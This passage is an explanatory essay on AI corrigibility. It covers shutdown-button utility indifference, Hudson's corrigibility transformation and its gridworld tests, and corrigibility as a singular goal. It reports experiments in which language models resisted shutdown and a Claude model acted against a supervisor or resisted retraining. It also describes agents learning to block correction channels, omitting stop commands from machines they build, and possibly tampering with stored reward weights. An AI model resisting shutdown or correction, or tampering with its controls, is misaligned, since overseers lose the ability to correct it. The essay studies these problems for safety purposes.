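*f*(*a*) = E[*U*_N | not pressed, *a*] − E[*U*_S | pressed, *a*].

This makes the expected utility the same whether or not someone presses the button, so the agent won't give up anything merely to change the chance of a press. The agent also shuts down after a press, because nothing it does afterwards can alter *f*(*a*).

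The agent also plans as though nobody will ever press the button, which can give it a reason to press the button itself. Suppose it gets 10 points if a coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails. If it only watches the coin, it expects 5 points. But it could build an arm that presses its button whenever the coin lands tails. The button then stays unpressed only after heads, so the expected score without a press is 10, and the adjustment gives the agent 10 points after tails as well. A courier robot built this way might arrange to have itself shut down whenever traffic was bad. Soares and colleagues think a different way of reasoning about hypothetical cases might solve this problem.

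They consider another weakness harder to fix. The agent has no reason to ensure that the machines it builds will obey the button. If the agent programs a delivery drone, and including a stop command would lower its score by a hundredth of a point, it will leave the command out, however much damage the drone could do after the agent shuts down.

### The corrigibility transformation

Thorstad argues that technical solutions to the shutdown problem have greatly reduced performance. Hudson's corrigibility transformation, published at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, is meant to make an agent accept updates without this loss. It has four steps.

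1. Let the agent refuse any update that comes through a designated channel, at no cost. The agent decides whether to refuse each time it chooses an action.
2. Train it to forecast the total reward that each action would bring under its original goal if it refused.
3. Pay it that forecast as soon as it chooses the action, whether it refuses or accepts, and let no later reward count.
4. Add a bonus, δ, if it accepts.

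If *Q*(*s*, *a*, refuse) is the forecast, the new rewards are

*R*(*s*, *a*, refuse) = *Q*(*s*, *a*, refuse)
*R*(*s*, *a*, accept) = *Q*(*s*, *a*, refuse) + δ.

In the robot's case, with a bonus of 0.1, the choices are worth the following.

| Choice | Original goal | Transformed goal |
|---|---|---|
| Carry on and accept the update | 0 | 10.1 |
| Carry on and refuse it for free | 10 | 10 |
| Block it at a cost of 1 and refuse | 9 | 9 |
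| Block it at a cost of 1 but agree to accept | 9 | 9.1 |

The robot has no reason to block the correction, because refusing it achieves the same result without losing a point. Once the robot is compensated for accepting, it gets 10 points whether it accepts or refuses, and the bonus makes accepting the better choice.

The last row shows that the bonus doesn't deter blocking, since a robot that blocks the channel and agrees to accept whatever arrives gets it too. Only the point it loses by blocking deters it. Without that loss, the robot would be indifferent between blocking and carrying on, so Hudson advises developers to penalize any disruption of the channel at least slightly. A forecasting error could also lead the robot to block, if it overestimated the value of blocking by more than a point.

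The robot earns the bonus for being willing to accept an update, even if none arrives, so it gains nothing by provoking one. It also receives its whole reward before it carries out the action, so tampering with its goal or its forecasts during the action cannot increase that reward.

Hudson proves that the transformed agent can take the same ordinary actions as the original, and so does equally well until someone sends an update. The proof assumes that the original goal assigns no value to its own survival, that the world responds to the agent's actions and not to its goal, and that the agent acts optimally on correct forecasts. An extension penalises actions that create new agents that can't be corrected, but somebody has to identify those actions first.

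The company would need to set all this up before it has a correction to make. Applying the transformation is itself an update, so a robot that already resists updates would resist it too.

### What happened in the gridworlds

Hudson tested the transformation in two simple grids. In the first, an agent had to cross two tiles to reach a goal, and each tile had a 90% chance of shutting it down. Only one tile was a designated shutdown channel. The agent could refuse that tile's signals, and it could press buttons to switch off either tile. Hudson wanted it to switch off the undesignated tile, then head for the goal and accept a designated shutdown if one came. Hudson trained each of five versions of the agent 64 times. The table shows how many of the 64 agents of each version did each thing when both tiles were active.

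| Version | Accepted designated shutdown | Switched off designated tile | Reached goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformed goal | 57 | 2 | 7 |
| Ordinary reward | 4 | 7 | 56 |
| Small extra reward for shutting down | 4 | 7 | 55 |
| Large extra reward for shutting down | 6 | 7 | 55 |
| Unable to refuse | 0 | 40 | 31 |

An agent that always accepted would shut down in about 58 of the 64 cases, given the 90% chance of a signal, so the transformed agents did almost exactly what Hudson wanted. They also reached the goal every time when the designated tile was off from the start. Taking away agents' ability to refuse backfired, because most of them learned to switch off the tile. So even a very simple agent can learn by trial and error to block corrections, without reasoning about its own goal.

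The comparison with the large extra reward is less informative. That agent could earn 128 points for shutting down and only 32 for reaching the goal, so accepting shutdown would have maximised its reward, but it evidently hadn't learned to accept. Hudson had first trained every version on routes that refused shutdown, and the transformed goal may have worked better partly because it was easier to learn from that starting point. The transformed goal also gave a fairly large bonus of 8 points for accepting.

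In the second grid, the agent earned a point for each fruit it picked. If it picked an unripe fruit under supervision, it would probably receive an update that made it pick only ripe fruit. Agents with the ordinary reward accepted the update about 5% of the time. Agents that couldn't refuse avoided the supervised fruit, picking an average of 0.33 in the grid with the most fruit, compared with 7.82 for ordinary agents. The transformed agents accepted 95% to 98% of the time, depending on how much fruit there was. Agents given a large reward for accepting did so almost as often where fruit was plentiful (96%), but less often where it was scarce (74%). They also ignored ripe fruit beside them to go looking for an update.

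Hudson also found that three language models were much less likely to evade oversight when given a prompt describing the transformed goal, but the prompt explicitly told them not to evade it.

Despite these results, a transformed agent may still resist correction through channels that nobody designated. If the company designates its radio link but forgets the power switch, the robot has no new reason to tolerate someone reaching for the switch. It might also cut off the radio link by accident, for example by taking a short cut through a tunnel with no signal. And an agent that is willing to accept updates can still do damage before anyone sends one.

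A trained network may also fail to learn the goal it is rewarded for, as the CoinRun agent did. Hudson replies that the training would still favour corrigible behaviour, because it always rewards accepting an update more than refusing it. That seems right for situations like those in training, but it doesn't show what the agent would do in unfamiliar ones.

### Corrigibility as the only goal

Hudson's method keeps the agent's original goal but removes the agent's reasons to protect that goal. *Corrigibility as a Singular Target* (Potham and Harms, 2025) proposes making a model's overriding objective to empower designated people to guide, correct and control it, so that it has no competing goal to protect. A robot with this objective would deliver parcels because the company had asked it to, and would stop just as readily if the company asked.

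According to the interviewer Robert Wiblin, Max Harms believes that even values most people share would become distorted as a powerful AI repeatedly improved itself, and could eventually lead it to seize control. Harms therefore wants an AI with no views of its own about how the world should be.

The proposal is attractive mainly because it might tolerate mistakes. A robot with a slightly wrong idea of careful delivery has a reason to keep it, whereas a mostly corrigible robot should let its developers correct its remaining flaws. *The Veto Variable* (2026) attributes a similar argument to Paul Christiano, who describes corrigibility as a broad basin that draws nearby agents towards it. Training that rewards deference and penalises avoiding shutdown could plausibly bring this about. But *The Veto Variable* conjectures that agents will more often treat their goals as settled and guard them,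 and concludes that no existing result decides between the two views.

The basin of corrigibility may also be narrower than it looks. Two networks that behave almost identically in tests can differ a lot inside, so a nearly corrigible model may need more than a small adjustment to become fully corrigible. If its remaining fault concerns who counts as authorised, it could reject correction from the people trying to fix it.

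Empowering someone is also hard to define. If the chatbot writes its own weekly fault report, it can choose which facts to put first, and that order may affect whether the manager approves a correction. The line between informing the manager and manipulating them is hard to draw, especially when the agent knows much more than the manager does. Harms has since acknowledged that a mathematical measure of corrigibility proposed for this approach would reward disastrous behaviour. The flaw is in one formula, but it shows how easily an apparently simple goal can go wrong. Wiblin reports that no AI company is pursuing the strategy, so it also hasn't been tested at scale.

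### How language models have responded

The most detailed evidence on real models concerns shutdown. Thorstad describes an experiment in which Schlatter and colleagues gave 13 language models a series of math problems, then warned them that asking for the next problem would shut them down. A model counted as resisting if it answered further problems anyway. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 resisted 88% to 95% of the time.

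A clear instruction to allow the shutdown reduced the rate of resistance to 2% in o3 and 0% in GPT-5, but only to 72% in Grok 4. Grok 4 still resisted 2% of the time when told that the shutdown took priority over every other instruction. In a follow-up by Google DeepMind's interpretability team, three models stopped resisting when they were told either how to shut themselves down or that a more capable system would replace them.

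Thorstad notes that the models were told to finish the problems and had no reason to think the shutdown served any purpose. They may therefore have been putting one instruction above another rather than trying to survive. The follow-up supports this explanation, because a model that was protecting itself should not have become more cooperative when told it would be replaced. But a chatbot that keeps answering customers after being ordered to stop is a problem for its operator whatever the cause. The operator can easily address it by explaining what the order means and testing whether the chatbot obeys.

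Evidence about changes to a model's goals is more worrying but less direct. Anthropic's 2025 report on Claude 4, which Thorstad also discusses, describes a fictional test in which the model acted against a supervisor to avoid being shut down. *Why Worry About Incorrigible Claude?* cites an earlier experiment on Claude as proof that models can resist attempts to retrain them. These tests show that models can resist in constructed situations, but not how often they do so in ordinary use. Newer models may also behave differently.

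### What operators need from a correction

Side effects matter because operators rarely get a correction right the first time. They need a correction that works, has side effects they can foresee, and can be undone, and the methods differ on all three.

| Correction | Does it work? | Can operators foresee the consequences? | Can they undo it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Re-estimating reward weights | Yes, if the features exist and stored policies suit the new trade-off | Largely, because stored forecasts show which choices will change | Yes, by restoring the old weights |
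| Policy composition | Yes, if some policy or reward model favours the wanted behaviour | Partly, by comparing outputs under the old and new mix | Yes, by restoring the old mix |
| Steering | For some behaviours, and often in only one direction | Poorly, so they need broad tests | Yes, by removing the vector |
| Model editing | Well for one response, less reliably for reworded requests | Partly for facts, poorly for moral judgements | Yes, if they kept the original or haven't edited the layer again |
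| Targeted fine-tuning | Usually, even for reworded requests | Poorly, because the lesson can spread to other subjects | Yes, if they kept the original or used a removable adapter |

Being able to undo a correction can make up for poor foresight. Suppose a correction has an 80% chance of gaining the company 10 points and a 20% chance of a side effect that loses it 50. If the company can't reverse the correction, the expected result is 8 − 10 = −2 points, and the company should leave the fault alone. If it can detect the side effect and reverse the correction after a tenth of the damage, the expected result is 8 − 1 = 7 points. This favours trying a steering vector before fine-tuning when both look equally likely to work, but only if someone is watching for the side effect.

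Restoring the old settings doesn't undo what the agent has already done, and a fault can survive in data. OpenAI found its goblins in the examples it was using to train a later model, so a company that restores an old model should also check what the faulty one wrote and where that text went.

Reversal also depends on the agent not tampering with the controls. If the robot can write to the computer that stores its reward weights or steering vector, it could in principle change them back. The company should therefore keep these settings, and the original parameters, on a system that the robot can't alter.

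A correction can even make the next one harder. Training a chatbot to stand firm against mistaken customers might make it resist its developers too. The company can test for this by giving the chatbot a harmless new instruction before and after each correction and checking that it still complies. Steering a model directly towards corrigibility can also make it more willing to comply with harmful requests.

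### Who may make corrections

An agent that is easy to correct may also be easy to change for the worse. *Why Worry About Incorrigible Claude?* responds to the complaint that safety researchers will object whatever a model does, warning that it could fight people if it resists change and that anyone could turn it to bad ends if it accepts change. The essay replies that researchers had been calling for corrigible AI for almost a decade, and that developers can't find and repair faults in a model that fights them.

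This explains why developers want corrigibility, but the risk of corruption remains. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) addresses this risk by distinguishing a corrigible agent, which defers to legitimate authority, from a submissive one, which follows anyone's instructions, including malicious ones. The courier chatbot should accept a new refund policy from the company and ignore a customer who claims to be the manager. It can't reliably distinguish the company from such a customer using only the text of a conversation, so the company should send policy changes through a channel that customers can't use.

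A secure channel shows that a message came from someone with access, but that person could still misuse it. For example, a manager could tell the chatbot to hide fees. The developer, the company and the customer may also want different things, and *Trustworthy Agentic AI* argues that deciding whose interests come first is partly a question of governance. It treats as unsolved the problem of designing an agent that defers to legitimate authority but still refuses misuse.

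Hudson proposes limiting which channels count, who may use them and which updates they may send, through voluntary commitments, regulation or oversight bodies. The courier company could let one manager change the opening hours, but require two people to approve any change to what the chatbot tells customers about prices, and keep a record of both kinds of change. This makes misuse harder, though it can delay an urgent correction. An order to stop could reasonably need fewer approvals than a new objective, because stopping the chatbot by mistake usually does less harm.

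These limits apply only to people who go through the channel. Someone who has a copy of the parameters can edit or fine-tune them without asking the agent, and researchers have used single edits to push a model's moral judgements in both directions. Making the agent resist correction would be a poor defence, because it would also hinder the developers and might not stop a thief, so the company also has to keep the parameters secure.
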